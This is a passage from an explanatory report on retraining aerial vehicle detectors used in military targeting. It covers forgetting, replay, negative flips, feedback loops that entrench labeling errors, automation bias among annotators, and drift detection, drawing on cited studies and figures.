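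Developers can recover some of the accuracy a detector loses in a new region without labeling every vehicle there. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) adapted detectors to new regions with labels that take less work than drawing a box around each vehicle. Average precision was 4% to 23% higher than with training on the original region alone. The team included researchers from the Army Research Laboratory, but the imagery did not show battlefield vehicles or scenes. The wide range suggests that developers can't predict how much adaptation will help in a new region without testing it there.

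### Four ways to retrain

Once developers have the new labels, they can use them in several ways.

| Method | Training data | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | All old and new labels | Old and new conditions both count | Slow, and behavior may change anywhere |
| Fine-tune on new data | New labels only | Fast | The detector forgets old conditions |
| Fine-tune with replay | New labels and a stored sample of old ones | Fairly fast, with less forgetting | The sample may leave out something important |
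| Keep a model for each region | Labels from that region | Changes in one region can't harm another | Fewer labels per model, and more models to test |

Training from scratch is the safest choice when developers have the time and can still use the entire archive. In a war, they may be short of time, and secrecy rules may block their access to part of the archive.

Fine-tuning adjusts the existing detector and can be very quick. After John Choi's simulated mission, for example, retraining took ten minutes.

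Separate models suit regions that differ a lot and rarely mix. They work less well for drones that cross from farmland into mountains, because a person or software has to switch models at the right moment. Snow also falls in more than one region, and each model would have to learn it separately. According to *Point, click, destroy*, training one algorithm might take 10,000 labeled images, so ten regional models trained independently might need 100,000. Starting each from a shared model would reduce that number. The review also reports that Maven's staff cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine in 2021–22. Many of those may not have been region-specific, but a large collection of models can require sorting on this scale.

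### Why detectors forget

A detector uses the same internal numbers for every class and every landscape. When developers train it on snow alone, the training algorithm changes those numbers to reduce the detector's errors on snowy images. It doesn't measure errors on desert images, so the same changes can ruin the detector in the desert. This is probably why extra training on asphalt made Lee's detector worse beside a dirt road.

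Detectors also forget because of missing labels. Suppose annotators draw boxes around the launchers in 500 new frames but skip the trucks because the detector already detects trucks. Training on those frames teaches the detector to treat trucks as background. If annotators don't have time to label every class, the old detector can label the old classes in the new frames, which saves labor but copies its mistakes into the training data.

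*The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) cites research on two-stage detectors in which most forgetting occurred in the part that names objects, while the part that places boxes largely kept its ability. An operator might therefore see a well-placed box around a tank, but with the label "truck".

Developers can try to protect old abilities without keeping old images. In a method called elastic weight consolidation, they add a penalty for changing the numbers on which the old performance most depended:

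total loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

Here *w*ᵢ is the current value of one of the model's internal numbers, *w*ᵢ\* is its value before the update, and *F*ᵢ estimates how important that number was to the old task. A larger λ protects more of the old ability but limits how much the model can learn. Another method, learning without forgetting, trains the new model to give outputs similar to the old model's while it learns the new task.

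*Latent Replay Detection* (2026), a study of detectors for very small computers, compared how much performance on earlier tasks was lost with these methods and with replay. Replay mixes stored old data into the new training.

| Method | Forgetting |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new data only | 85.3% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.8% |
| Learning without forgetting | 72.1% |
| Replay, iCaRL method | 54.2% |
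| Replay, ERD method | 48.6% |

Replay worked best of the five methods, but about half the damage remained. The images were not taken from overhead, so the percentages won't carry over to drone video, though the ranking may. The two replay methods needed more memory than the small computers had. The study's own method stores compressed internal features instead of full images. In a test on everyday photographs, with ten classes learned first and ten more added later, it showed no forgetting. However, it was less accurate overall than full-sized detectors, so it had less accuracy to lose.

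### How replay works

In replay, developers keep a sample of old frames with their labels. Each training step adjusts the detector using a small batch of new and stored frames, for example eight of each. A change that helps in snow but harms detection in the desert raises the penalty on the stored desert frames, so the algorithm favors changes that work for both.

The choice of stored frames matters because replay protects only what the sample contains. *Learning on the Fly* (2026) compared ways to choose frames for indoor drones that learned five classes one at a time. Two of the methods first measure the detector's recall on a pool of older images (up to 800 by default). One then replays the images with the lowest recall, normally 200 of them. The other favors images whose recall has fallen most since the detector learned them.

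These rules can pick different images. If recall on a blurred frame has always been 0.2, the first rule selects it for its low recall, although the detector has forgotten nothing there. If recall on a clear frame has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, the second rule gives it priority because of the drop. Choosing by the drop seems better suited to preventing forgetting, while choosing by low recall may use up the budget on frames the detector was never going to handle well. Good selection can also save time. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* cites a replay method that cut training time by 46.25% on a dataset of driving in bad weather by choosing the old samples that conflicted most with the current update.

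For a military detector, the stored sample probably needs the same kind of regional and seasonal quotas as the frames sent for labeling, or retraining may make the detector less accurate on terrain that is rare in the archive. A few hundred stored frames are also easier to clear for release to a contractor than an entire archive.

Replaying stored frames can do harm when the correct label for a given appearance has changed. If the stored frames still label the army's new ammunition truck "civilian truck", each batch trains the detector on both the old label and the new one. Annotators have to correct the stored frames before anyone trains on them.

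### New misses behind a better average

Suppose a held-out test set contains 1,000 labeled vehicles. The old detector finds 800 and the new one finds 850, so recall has risen from 80% to 85%. Comparing the detectors vehicle by vehicle also shows which vehicles each one found.

| | New detector finds it | New detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector finds it | 750 | 50 |
| Old detector misses it | 100 | 100 |

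Machine-learning researchers call the 50 vehicles in the upper right *negative flips*, cases that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. They don't appear in the average because it reflects only the difference between gains and losses. A rise from 800 to 850 could also come from 50 gains and no losses, or from 200 gains and 150 losses.

Some negative flips come from forgetting, and these tend to be concentrated in one class or type of terrain. Others are closer to chance. A detector trained from scratch starts with random weights, so two detectors trained on the same labels will miss somewhat different vehicles. The display threshold can also cause flips. If the threshold is 0.35 and a vehicle's score slips from 0.38 to 0.33, its box disappears, although the new detector may still rank the vehicle above nearly all the background. Testers should therefore set the threshold again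 for each new version before counting its misses.

These changes affect operators because operators learn where a detector is reliable and search the other areas themselves. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 vehicles are in the open and 400 are in woods. Operators know that the old detector is good in the open and poor in woods, so they search only the woods by eye, where they spot 80% of the vehicles it misses. After the update, they still search only the woods.

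| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's finds in the open (of 600) | 570 | 530 |
| Detector's finds in woods (of 400) | 230 | 320 |
| Operators' additional finds in woods | 136 | 64 |
| Total for detector and operators | 936 | 914 |

The new detector finds 50 more vehicles than the old one, but the detector and operators together find 22 fewer. The new detector is better in woods, where operators were already making up for the old one's weakness, but worse in the open, where nobody checks. If operators knew this and searched the open ground as well as they search the woods, they would find another 56 vehicles, for a total of 970. That would take time they may not have, since they had learned to skip the open ground.

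Researchers who study people working with AI describe this kind of update as incompatible with the user's experience. A simple measure of compatibility is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, here 750 out of 800, or about 94%. Developers can raise it by adding a term to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the objects the old detector found

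A larger λ helps the new detector keep more of the old one's successes, but the detector may improve less overall. The extra term also doesn't protect detections of objects outside the training data, so developers still have to count negative flips on the held-out test set, by class and terrain, and tell operators where they occur. Telling the operators in this example that recall rose five points would not help them. If most of the new misses were launchers, it would help to tell them to check open ground again, especially for launchers.

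Every retraining carries this risk, which is a reason not to retrain a detector that still works well. Frequent updates make the risk worse because operators have little time to learn one version's weaknesses before the next arrives. Maven's early retraining happened about once every 20 hours, so operators could hardly have learned each version's weaknesses.

### Schedule, trigger or request

Retraining on a *schedule* is the easiest to plan because annotators, testers and operators all know when the next version is due, as with the 90-day cycles of the 18th Airborne Corps. But the first snow may fall the day after a release, leaving the detector without retraining for the new conditions until the next cycle. When little has changed since the last release, the schedule still produces an unneeded version with new misses.

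Retraining on a *measured trigger* begins when performance falls below an agreed level. *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* gives three reasons this is difficult: developers usually have only a few examples from the new conditions, they don't know what kind of change has occurred or how large it is, and they have to weigh the cost of retraining against the consequences of poor performance.

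With few labeled examples, it is hard to tell whether a detector has gotten worse. If its recall used to be 72% and it finds 30 of 50 labeled vehicles (60%) in the first snow, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so its recall may not have changed. Labeling 200 vehicles would narrow the interval to about 7 points either way, but that takes time while the snow is on the ground.

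A statistical change in the imagery can also trigger an alarm, without any labels. *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* objects that such triggers ignore the resources retraining requires. Suppose a detector misses 40 more vehicles a week in snow and retraining takes three weeks. The same alarm would go off whether the snow lasted four weeks or 17, but the new version could prevent at most 40 misses in the first case and up to 560 in the second. No formula can supply the value of preventing a miss, so a commander also has to decide how many hours of annotators' and testers' time it is worth.

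Retraining on *request* relies on people who know what has happened. In Ukraine in 2022, American staff saw that their algorithms did not suit tanks or snow, and Manson says they called the vendors and had the algorithms retrained overnight. Staff can request retraining before any measurement, and even before the change itself if intelligence shows that a brigade is getting new equipment. But people request fixes for failures they notice, and the extra errors in bad weather are mostly missed objects, which operators may not notice.

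A sensible arrangement would combine the three. A slow regular schedule limits how old the detector can get, a trigger based on measurements catches declines between releases, and operators can request an urgent update when they expect a decline. None of the studies above compares this combination with each method alone on a military detector.

In *Rapid Retraining Architecture for Deploying AI/ML at the Speed of Relevance* (2023), Chen, Dorn and colleagues at the drone maker General Atomics describe a retraining trigger in a fielded product that identifies objects at sea for an operator. Each model goes into the field with a record of its performance in development. When its performance in use does not match that record, software sends a report to the developers. The company says this cut the time needed to learn from field errors from months or years to weeks or days, and that accuracy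 has risen by roughly 10.6%.

The accuracy figure is normalized, so the actual level is unknown, and the dataset grew by about 11% over the same period. The paper also claims that automation cuts the time needed to release a model by 75%. That figure covers a developer's clicks, typing and brief mental steps, which fell from an estimated 222 seconds to 54. It leaves out labeling, computing time and the harder decisions about which model to release. The saving is therefore less than three minutes per run, and it is a poor measure of how soon operators get a better detector.

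### Why refitting is not enough

Automation can also make it too easy to retrain without asking what went wrong. In *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models* (2021), Brower-Sinning of the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the usual automated pipelines just refit an old model to new data, as if the new data were like the original training data and the old model's parameters were still suitable. They use no information about why the model was performing poorly and have no informed way to decide how to combine old and new data.

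Brower-Sinning proposed three steps before retraining. Software would *analyze* how the new data differ from the old, *audit* where the model failed and with what consequences, and *select* data for retraining on that basis. The audit would also check for new clusters, meaning groups of similar examples absent from the original data. A new type of launcher might appear as such a cluster. The results could go to a data scientist or straight into the automated pipeline.

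Her article describes unfinished work. The team planned to test the software on a simple set of colors and on small pictures of clothing, and to compare its recommendations with a data scientist's. Neither test resembles finding vehicles under nets, but the criticism applies well to detectors because the right response depends on the kind of change. *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) also warns that retraining may not fully restore a system.

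An automatic refit might work reasonably well after the first snow, if annotators had labeled enough snowy vehicles and the pipeline replayed old frames. After the tanks left, it would use days of computing on a problem that adjusting the scores could have fixed. After the army adopted the civilian truck, it would train on contradictory labels and produce a new version on time, with no sign that anything was wrong.

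## How can the loop entrench labeling errors?

Retraining improves a detector only where the new labels differ from what the old detector would have produced. In a feedback loop, many labels start out as the old detector's own boxes, and people correct only some of them. If nobody corrects a mistake, it enters the training data, the next detector learns it, and the next reviewer sees it again as a suggestion. A labeling error that each round of the loop passes on to the next model is called an entrenched error. Entrenched errors arise even when everyone involved is trying to do the job well, so they are a separate problem from opponents corrupting labels on purpose.

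### Four ways to pass on an error

*Unreviewed misses become background.* If nobody finds the netted vehicle in the drone example, training lowers its score from 0.22 to perhaps 0.10, which makes selection software less likely to pick the frame. Developers can worsen the problem by collecting false alarms as background examples. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* explains that when labels are missing, a search for high-scoring unlabeled regions also picks up real objects.

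*Suggested boxes sway reviewers.* When a blurred vehicle is already labeled "tank", a reviewer needs a reason to reject the label rather than a reason to choose a class. Boxes also direct attention. After checking six boxes in a frame, a reviewer may feel finished and miss a seventh vehicle that has no box.

*Accepted output may be treated as independent evidence.* When a reviewer accepts a detector's label, the archive may list it as verified by a person, as if the person and the detector had each identified the vehicle separately. The more often a reviewer accepts wrong labels, the less evidence the acceptance adds. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), Levy, Agrawal and colleagues measured this among clinicians who marked medical terms in patient notes. The clinicians kept more than 99% of fully correct suggestions, but the median clinician also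 accepted 17% of wrong labels, and one accepted 58%.

Suppose a detector names the right class 80% of the time. With a reviewer like the median clinician, about 96% of the accepted labels would be right. That would fall to about 87% with a reviewer like the least careful clinician, and to 80% with one who accepts everything. In each case, the archive would list the accepted labels as verified. A second reviewer may add little if both see the same suggestion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when the same machine suggestions have influenced them all.

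*An early error in a class definition spreads.* Suppose the first labeling guide for a theater shows a covered supply truck as an example of "launcher". Annotators then label 2,000 covered trucks as launchers. The detector learns to do the same, and new annotators learn the class partly from its suggestions. The labels now match the guide, the archive and the detector, so a consistency check doesn't reveal the error.

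### A simple model of recall

Some arithmetic shows how misses can build up. Let *r* be the detector's recall, *c* the chance that people keep a correct detection as a label, and *a* the chance that people find and label an object the detector missed. If the next detector's recall equals the share of objects with labels, then:

*r*(next) = *c* · *r* + *a* · (1 − *r*)

With 1,000 vehicles, a recall of 80%, *c* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.05, the detector finds 800 vehicles, and people keep 760 of those as labels. They also label 10 of the 200 it missed, for a total of 770 labels, so the next detector has a recall of 77%.

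Recall stops changing when the labels people wrongly discard balance the misses they find, which happens at:

*r* = *a* / (1 − *c* + *a*)

With *c* = 0.95, recall settles at 50% if *a* = 0.05 and at 80% if *a* = 0.20. The final recall depends only on the ratio of *a* to 1 − *c*, the share of correct detections that people wrongly discard. Doubling *a* from 0.05 to 0.10 raises final recall from 50% to 67%, and so does halving 1 − *c* from 0.05 to 0.025.

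If developers also test the detector on the loop's own labels, they count only the objects that somebody labeled. The measured recall is then:

*c* · *r* / (*c* · *r* + *a* · (1 − *r*))

For a loop that starts at 80% with *a* = 0.05, the two figures develop as follows.

| Rounds of retraining | True recall | Recall by the loop's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | 68% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 97% |
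| 20 | 54% | 96% |
| Settled | 50% | 95% |

True recall falls by 30 points, while measured recall falls by about four. Once a loop has settled, measured recall always equals *c*, whatever the true recall is. Measured recall is also 95% in the loop with *a* = 0.20, although its detector finds 80% of the vehicles and the other loop's detector finds 50%.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) found something similar with real labels when they relabeled four public image collections for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. One was KITTI, which contains street scenes filmed from a car. Three detectors trained on KITTI's original labels had an average precision between 65 and 79 when tested against those labels, but about 27 against the fuller ones. Three open-vocabulary detectors not trained on those original labels stayed level or improved, and the best rose from 29 to 39. Part of this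 gap comes from a difference in labeling rules, because the new labels cover areas that KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabeled. On two of the other three collections, the trained detectors lost only about four to seven points, and on the third they gained.

### How far to trust the model

The model assumes that each round's labels replace the old ones, that *a* and *c* stay constant, and that every object is equally hard to find. It leaves out false alarms. Its strongest assumption is that a detector learns to find only the share of objects that people labeled, when real detectors find a larger share.

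*Soft Sampling* tested this by deleting labels from a public collection of everyday photographs and training a standard two-stage detector on the rest. The detector scored 81.3 mAP on test images with all labels in place, 76.8 with 30% of them deleted, and 69.1 with half deleted. The detector trained with 30% missing still reached 84 mAP on its own training images, so it had not simply learned to treat the unlabeled objects as background. It gave them lower scores but still ranked them above the real background. An earlier paper, *Scalable, High-Quality Object Detection* (2014), had predicted these lower scores and expected them to reduce recall. Developers who keep the old display threshold may therefore hide boxes that the new detector still ranks correctly.

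Recall settles much higher if the next detector also finds some of the objects that nobody labeled. With *a* = 0.05, finding a tenth of them raises the level at which recall settles from 50% to 76%, and finding half raises it to 95%.

Deleting labels at random gives an optimistic picture of military loops because it doesn't test whether a detector can generalize to the particular objects a loop leaves out. *Soft Sampling* removed labels evenly across classes, so each car that lost its label still resembled many labeled cars. A loop leaves out the vehicles that are hard for both the detector and the reviewers to spot. Suppose *a* is 0.20 for vehicles in the open but only 0.01 for vehicles under nets. With *c* = 0.95 for both, recall settles at 80% in the open and 17% under nets, which leaves the detector few labeled examples of netted vehicles to learn from.

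### How suggestions change what people find

The experiment by Levy and colleagues comes closest to measuring *a*. In one part, software had already marked the easy terms in the notes, about 76% of the total. Clinicians could accept, change or delete these suggestions, but had to find the other terms themselves. Clinicians with suggestions found a median of 58% of the terms the software had left unmarked, compared with 74% for clinicians without suggestions. The gap was wider for compound terms, at 31% compared with 64%.

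Only three clinicians worked without suggestions, so that comparison is weak on its own. But the researchers also compared each clinician's work with their own earlier work. Those who now had suggestions found 12% less of the unmarked material than before, on average, while those without found 4% more. The clinicians did not notice the change, and all of them believed the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to find.

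If analysts reacted to boxes as the clinicians did to marked text, an *a* of 0.20 would fall to about 0.16, and recall in the model would settle at 76% instead of 80%. With the larger effect for compound terms, it would settle at 66%. Applying results from text to images is rough, but it suggests that showing analysts suggested boxes would, by itself, cause a moderate decline. Recall would fall to 50% only if people almost entirely stopped looking for misses.

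In a single round of work, clinicians who had suggestions still found slightly more terms overall, because they overlooked fewer easy ones. Levy and colleagues conclude that suggestions may be useful when people act directly on the result, but risky when the result trains the next model. A display that suits a mission could therefore be wrong for labeling.

### How suggestions change the class people choose

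Several image-labeling experiments measured how much more often people choose a class when the software proposes it. In *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023), Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues used four image collections, and Penquitt and colleagues checked samples from their four. The table gives the increase in percentage points, then the increase that remained after a statistical correction.

| Images | Increase | After correction | Source |
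|---|---|---|---|
| Small everyday photographs | 4.9 | 2.6 | Schmarje and colleagues |
| Turkeys | 4.8 | 1.7 | Schmarje and colleagues |
| Plankton | 5.7 | 4.6 | Schmarje and colleagues |
| Mouse bone | 11.8 | 9.1 | Schmarje and colleagues |
| Kitchen objects (COCO) | 16.8 | 7.2 | Penquitt and colleagues |
| Animals (COCO) | 4.5 | 3.5 | Penquitt and colleagues |
| Mixed photographs (Pascal VOC) | 7.0 | 3.2 | Penquitt and colleagues |
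| City streets (Cityscapes) | 6.1 | 5.5 | Penquitt and colleagues |
| Street scenes (KITTI) | −1.8 | −1.5 | Penquitt and colleagues |

The effect varies widely and is absent on KITTI, whose classes include cars and pedestrians. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that it depends on how ambiguous the images are and how distinct the classes are. For military labels, suggesting "truck" in clear daylight probably does little harm, but suggesting "T-72" for a blurred tank that might be a T-90 is more likely to determine the label.

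Schmarje and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula. If *P* is the share of people who would choose a class unprompted, the share who accept it as a suggestion is about:

*A* = *δ* + (0.99 − *δ*) · *P*

Here *δ* is how strongly the suggestion influences people. In the user data, it varied by collection, from about 10% for small photographs to 36% for mouse bone and 58% for plankton. When the software suggests a mouse bone class that only 20% of people would have chosen unprompted, about 49% choose it. A poor suggestion can thus come close to a majority, and majority voting would often record it as the truth.

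### Effort, definitions and attitudes

Beck and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, using tables of figures instead of images. They had 2,784 online workers check statements about greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had produced the statements, but the researchers had written them and planted the errors. Each worker saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted toward the results, and four of those came with incorrect statements.

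Half of the workers only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while the others also had to type in the correct value. The extra step led workers to flag fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. These effects offset each other, so accuracy was similar, at 68% when a correction was required and 66% when it was not. It did not differ once the researchers allowed for differences between workers. An operator faces the same kind of choice, because accepting a box takes one click and redrawing it takes several.

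The type of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the definitions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. This suggests that annotators could easily miss the error in the "launcher" example, because the suggestion looks reasonable and they would need to understand the class well to see the mistake. If the guide itself were wrong, even a careful annotator would confirm the suggestion.

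In the experiment, people with a favorable view of AI let more errors through than skeptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, nor did showing three wrong suggestions at the start. These results show what changes people's response to suggestions, but because everyone saw suggestions, they don't show how the same people would have done without them.

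Other studies found reviewers less easily misled by suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), non-experts corrected many wrong suggestions. In *PEANUT* (2023), people who marked the sources of sounds in video were more accurate with machine help. The researchers suspect that the software drew more consistent boxes and that people working by hand got tired. Suggested boxes may therefore improve the outline of an object but make people less likely to look for other objects.

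### Seventy-two seconds

Even if all 20 or so people in a targeting cell did nothing else, the Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour would leave 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. If only five of the 20 reviewed detections, each detection would get 18 seconds. Probasco describes the goal as one for firing units, however, and does not say that such a cell would make all 1,000 decisions.

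For comparison, Beck's workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each table after the first three. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), finding and outlining unmarked pedestrians in street scenes took people about 44 seconds of work per box. An analyst who did this for one missed vehicle would have less than half a minute left for the targeting decision.

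Rushed reviewers are probably more influenced by a model's suggestions. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestions when they had less time. Their own results are less clear. Time and accuracy had almost no direct correlation, but after the researchers controlled for other differences, slower workers missed fewer errors and wrongly rejected more correct suggestions.

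CSIS describes validation in Maven Smart System as quick and straightforward, and argues that the software can speed up decisions without making analysis less rigorous. Neither CSIS nor Probasco gives an error rate for the labels that analysts validate, so their accounts don't show whether quick validation makes the labels less accurate.

### Loans, patrols and detectors

Statisticians call a related difficulty the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. If its scoring model wrongly rates farmers as risky, the bank lends to few of them and collects little evidence that could correct the model. A detector's display similarly determines which objects operators are likely to judge.

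Critics of predictive policing describe a self-reinforcing version of this loop. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records list 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. Software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records one new crime there each day. After 100 days, the records show 111 crimes in that district and 10 in the other. These records seem to confirm the forecast, even though the actual amount of crime was the same in both districts.

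Early accidents in the data can last even when patrols are sent in proportion to the records, which sounds fairer. An urn that starts with one red and one blue ball models this rule. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same color. The rule favors neither color, but the share of red balls may eventually settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the luck of the first few draws.

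One correction is to weight each finding by the inverse of the probability that its frame would be searched. If a frame had a 1-in-50 chance of a full search, a vehicle found in it counts 50 times. The method fails for frames that have no chance of being searched, because they produce no findings to weight.

Levy and colleagues warn of a similar loop in machine learning, in which models train on their own output and grow more confident in their errors. But the comparison with policing has limits. Annotators can reopen last month's video, which a patrol cannot do with last month's unrecorded crimes. A detector can also apply what it learned from a tank in one valley to a tank in the next, while the patrol software in the example only adds up crimes by district. And whether a vehicle was present is a physical fact, while crime records depend partly on what officers choose to record.

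The loan example is also limited because the bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, while an army may never learn what was under a particular camouflage net.

### When a loop corrects itself

In the recall model, a feedback loop improves a detector that starts below the settling point. For example, a detector that starts at 30% recall in a new region climbs toward 50% even when people find only 5% of its misses. This could help explain why a loop looks successful in its first rounds.

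If people never discard a correct detection, recall rises toward 100% for any *a* above zero. The rise may be slow. With *a* = 0.05, recall takes about 14 rounds to go from 80% to 90%. If nobody looks for misses, *a* is zero and recall falls every round. With *c* = 0.95, it drops from 80% to 48% in ten rounds.

Experiments show that starting from machine suggestions need not ruin a detector, provided that people check every image completely and add the missing labels. *IAdet* compared a detector trained during assisted labeling with one trained afterward on the finished labels. After a simulated annotator had worked through the whole collection, the first detector ended only 5% below the second. The test was easy because it had a single class that appeared in every image.

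Keeping old labels also helps. Suppose developers have 10,000 frames that annotators have searched completely, and each round adds 1,000 frames that operators reviewed in haste. After ten rounds, half of the training set is still carefully labeled, whereas none of it would be if the new frames had replaced the old ones. But the carefully labeled share keeps shrinking unless some frames in each round also get a full search.

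A loop is therefore likely to keep working well if people find a good share of the missed objects, rarely discard correct detections, and don't repeatedly overlook the same kind of object. More rounds of relabeling don't correct a wrong class definition, because every new label repeats the error. To correct it, someone has to compare the labels with outside evidence, such as a captured vehicle or a clearer photograph.

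### Labeling without suggestions and searching for misses

Annotators who work without suggestions cannot be swayed by them, but they work more slowly and overlook some easy objects. Clinicians without suggestions found 89% of the terms that the software could have marked correctly. Levy and colleagues propose letting one annotator work without suggestions and then having a second add anything useful from the machine's output. This should preserve the independent search and still catch easy oversights, though they did not test it. Marking suggestions as high or low confidence, which they tested, had no noticeable effect.

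A cheaper option is to make the search for missed objects a separate task. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a workflow in which one person draws a box, another checks it, and a third looks for further objects of the same class. The workflow's developers reported correct coverage of 97.9% of images. Beck and colleagues also recommend that one group judge suggestions and another correct them, so that people don't create more work for themselves by rejecting a suggestion.

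Penquitt and colleagues divided the work this way when they relabeled their four collections. In three passes, people saw the points that others had placed on objects and added any missing ones. Others then drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged each object's class. Experts later searched samples of the images to see how many objects each set of labels had missed.

| Collection | Missing from the original labels | Missing after relabeling |
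|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

Even this much effort left about 4% to 12% of the objects unlabeled, in photographs where nothing was deliberately hidden. One or two annotators looking for camouflaged vehicles would presumably miss more. Still, in the recall model a higher *a* keeps the loop from settling at low recall, so a dedicated search is probably the best use of limited labeling time. Random audits, which testers need anyway to measure recall, provide some of these searches.

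### Weighting labels by their source

Developers can give machine-made labels less influence than labels from people:

total loss = loss on human labels + *w* × loss on unreviewed machine labels

With *w* = 0.3, a mistake in an unreviewed label has less than a third of its usual effect. Weighting labels this way requires a record of each label's source. Labels accepted in one click should probably have their own category, between human and machine labels.

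Developers can also reduce the influence of unlabeled regions. *Soft Sampling* gives a region far from any labeled object about a quarter of the normal weight. For an unlabeled vehicle that a detector scores at 0.90, the penalty falls from about 2.30 to 0.58. With half the labels missing, this method raised mAP from 69.1 to 73.5. Removing the false background signal entirely gave 74.5, so the method undid most of the harm from that signal. The remaining gap to 81.3, the result with all labels, came from having fewer labeled examples.

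Yang and colleagues changed the loss to treat an unlabeled region as possibly an object. The change helped slightly, by 0.2 to 0.3 mAP, even when they had deleted no labels, perhaps because the original labels were already incomplete. Zhang and colleagues adapted the loss for one-stage detectors.

Using a model to fill in missing labels worked less well in *Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets* (2020). With 48% of the labels missing, mAP was about 17% lower than with full labels, and machine-made labels recovered about 4%. All these methods reduce the damage from missing labels, but none provides a label for a vehicle that the detector scores near zero.

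### Finding and repairing old errors

Label-error detection runs a detector over images that already have labels and lists the places where the two disagree. A confident box with no label may mark an overlooked vehicle. Penquitt and colleagues tested three such methods on real errors in their four collections, and all three did worse than a much simpler rule that ranked boxes with no matching label by the detector's confidence. At the rule's best setting, 28% to 57% of the boxes it listed were real label errors, and it found 44% to 62% of all the errors. Reviewing every unmatched box would have found nearly all of them, but reviewers would have had to check roughly 50 to 250 boxes for each real error.

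In a loop, this method misses the errors its detector misses. In an earlier study of pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues looked for 330 missing or badly placed labels. One detector proposed boxes for only 186 of them and another for 260, and no ranking of the proposals could recover the rest. When the researchers included smaller pedestrians, up to 66% of the errors went undetected. A loop's own detector would be a particularly poor choice because it was trained on the labels it is supposed to check. A detector from another developer, trained on other data, is more likely to produce boxes that differ from those labels.

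Relabeling old data can remove an error at its source, but careless relabeling adds new ones. In the pedestrian study, the method that took the least work, about 38 seconds per box, asked 11 people whether each box showed a pedestrian. It introduced several hundred errors, and the researchers found that low-quality methods added more errors than they removed. Results improved when they asked two separate questions, whether the object was a real person and what that person was doing. For the "launcher" class, an annotator could similarly record whether a launch rail is visible and whether a cover hides the cargo. If the class definition later turns out to be wrong, software can work out the new class from those answers.

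Running the correction formula from Schmarje and colleagues in reverse can also repair some old labels. If 49% of reviewers accepted a suggested class on the mouse bone images, the formula estimates that only 20% would have chosen it without the suggestion. But this method requires many answers per object and an estimate of *δ*, so some people have to label the same images without suggestions. A military archive that holds only one analyst's click per box does not have enough information to use this method.

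Developers can rarely relabel an entire archive, so they have to choose where to start. Records of each label's origin let them begin with boxes that one person accepted without changes, in classes whose definitions have caused disputes. Those records don't include vehicles that were never boxed, so annotators have to search old frames again to find them, starting with the terrain where full searches have found the most missed vehicles.

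## Why can a detector's decline go unnoticed, and what reveals it?

A detector can get worse while most of the boxes it draws are still right. Suppose snow cuts a detector's recall from 80% to 60% while its precision stays at 90%. With 100 enemy vehicles in the area, it now draws about 67 boxes instead of 89, and the operator still rejects one in ten. The operator would see the same numbers if recall had stayed at 80% and a quarter of the vehicles had left.

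### Why nobody notices

Operators see every false alarm on the screen, but they learn of a missed vehicle only if someone finds it another way. A patrol may not reach the vehicle's location until weeks later, if at all.

The developers' own tests may not reveal a decline, because an unchanged detector gets the same score on an unchanged test set whatever is happening in the field. If the test frames date from June, a test in January still measures how well the detector works in June. A new version may do better on the June frames but worse in snow, and its developers will report progress. If they replace the old frames with winter ones, they can no longer compare the new scores with the old. They therefore need both a fixed test set and a current one.

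Averages can hide a detector's decline on rare classes. Suppose an area holds 950 trucks and 50 launchers, and the detector finds 80% of each. If it later finds 82% of the trucks but only 30% of the launchers, overall recall falls only from 80% to 79.4%, although the detector now misses 35 launchers instead of 10. Mean average precision is somewhat more sensitive to such a decline because it gives every class equal weight, but with 15 classes, a 50-point drop in one class's average precision still lowers the mean by only 3.3 points.

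High confidence doesn't show that all is well either. In the Air Force's 2021 test, the program was confident and mostly wrong.

### Comparing image features

A drift alarm is software that compares recent data with older data and alerts developers when the two differ. The most common kind compares the images themselves, so it needs no labels. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the guide to one of the Pentagon's tools for testing AI data, describes several versions.

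1. Developers choose a reference set, usually a sample of the training images.
2. A model computes an embedding for each reference image.
3. The same model computes embeddings for a batch of new frames, for example one day's.
4. A statistical test calculates how often chance alone would produce so large a difference between the two sets. If the answer is below a chosen level, usually 5%, the alarm goes off.

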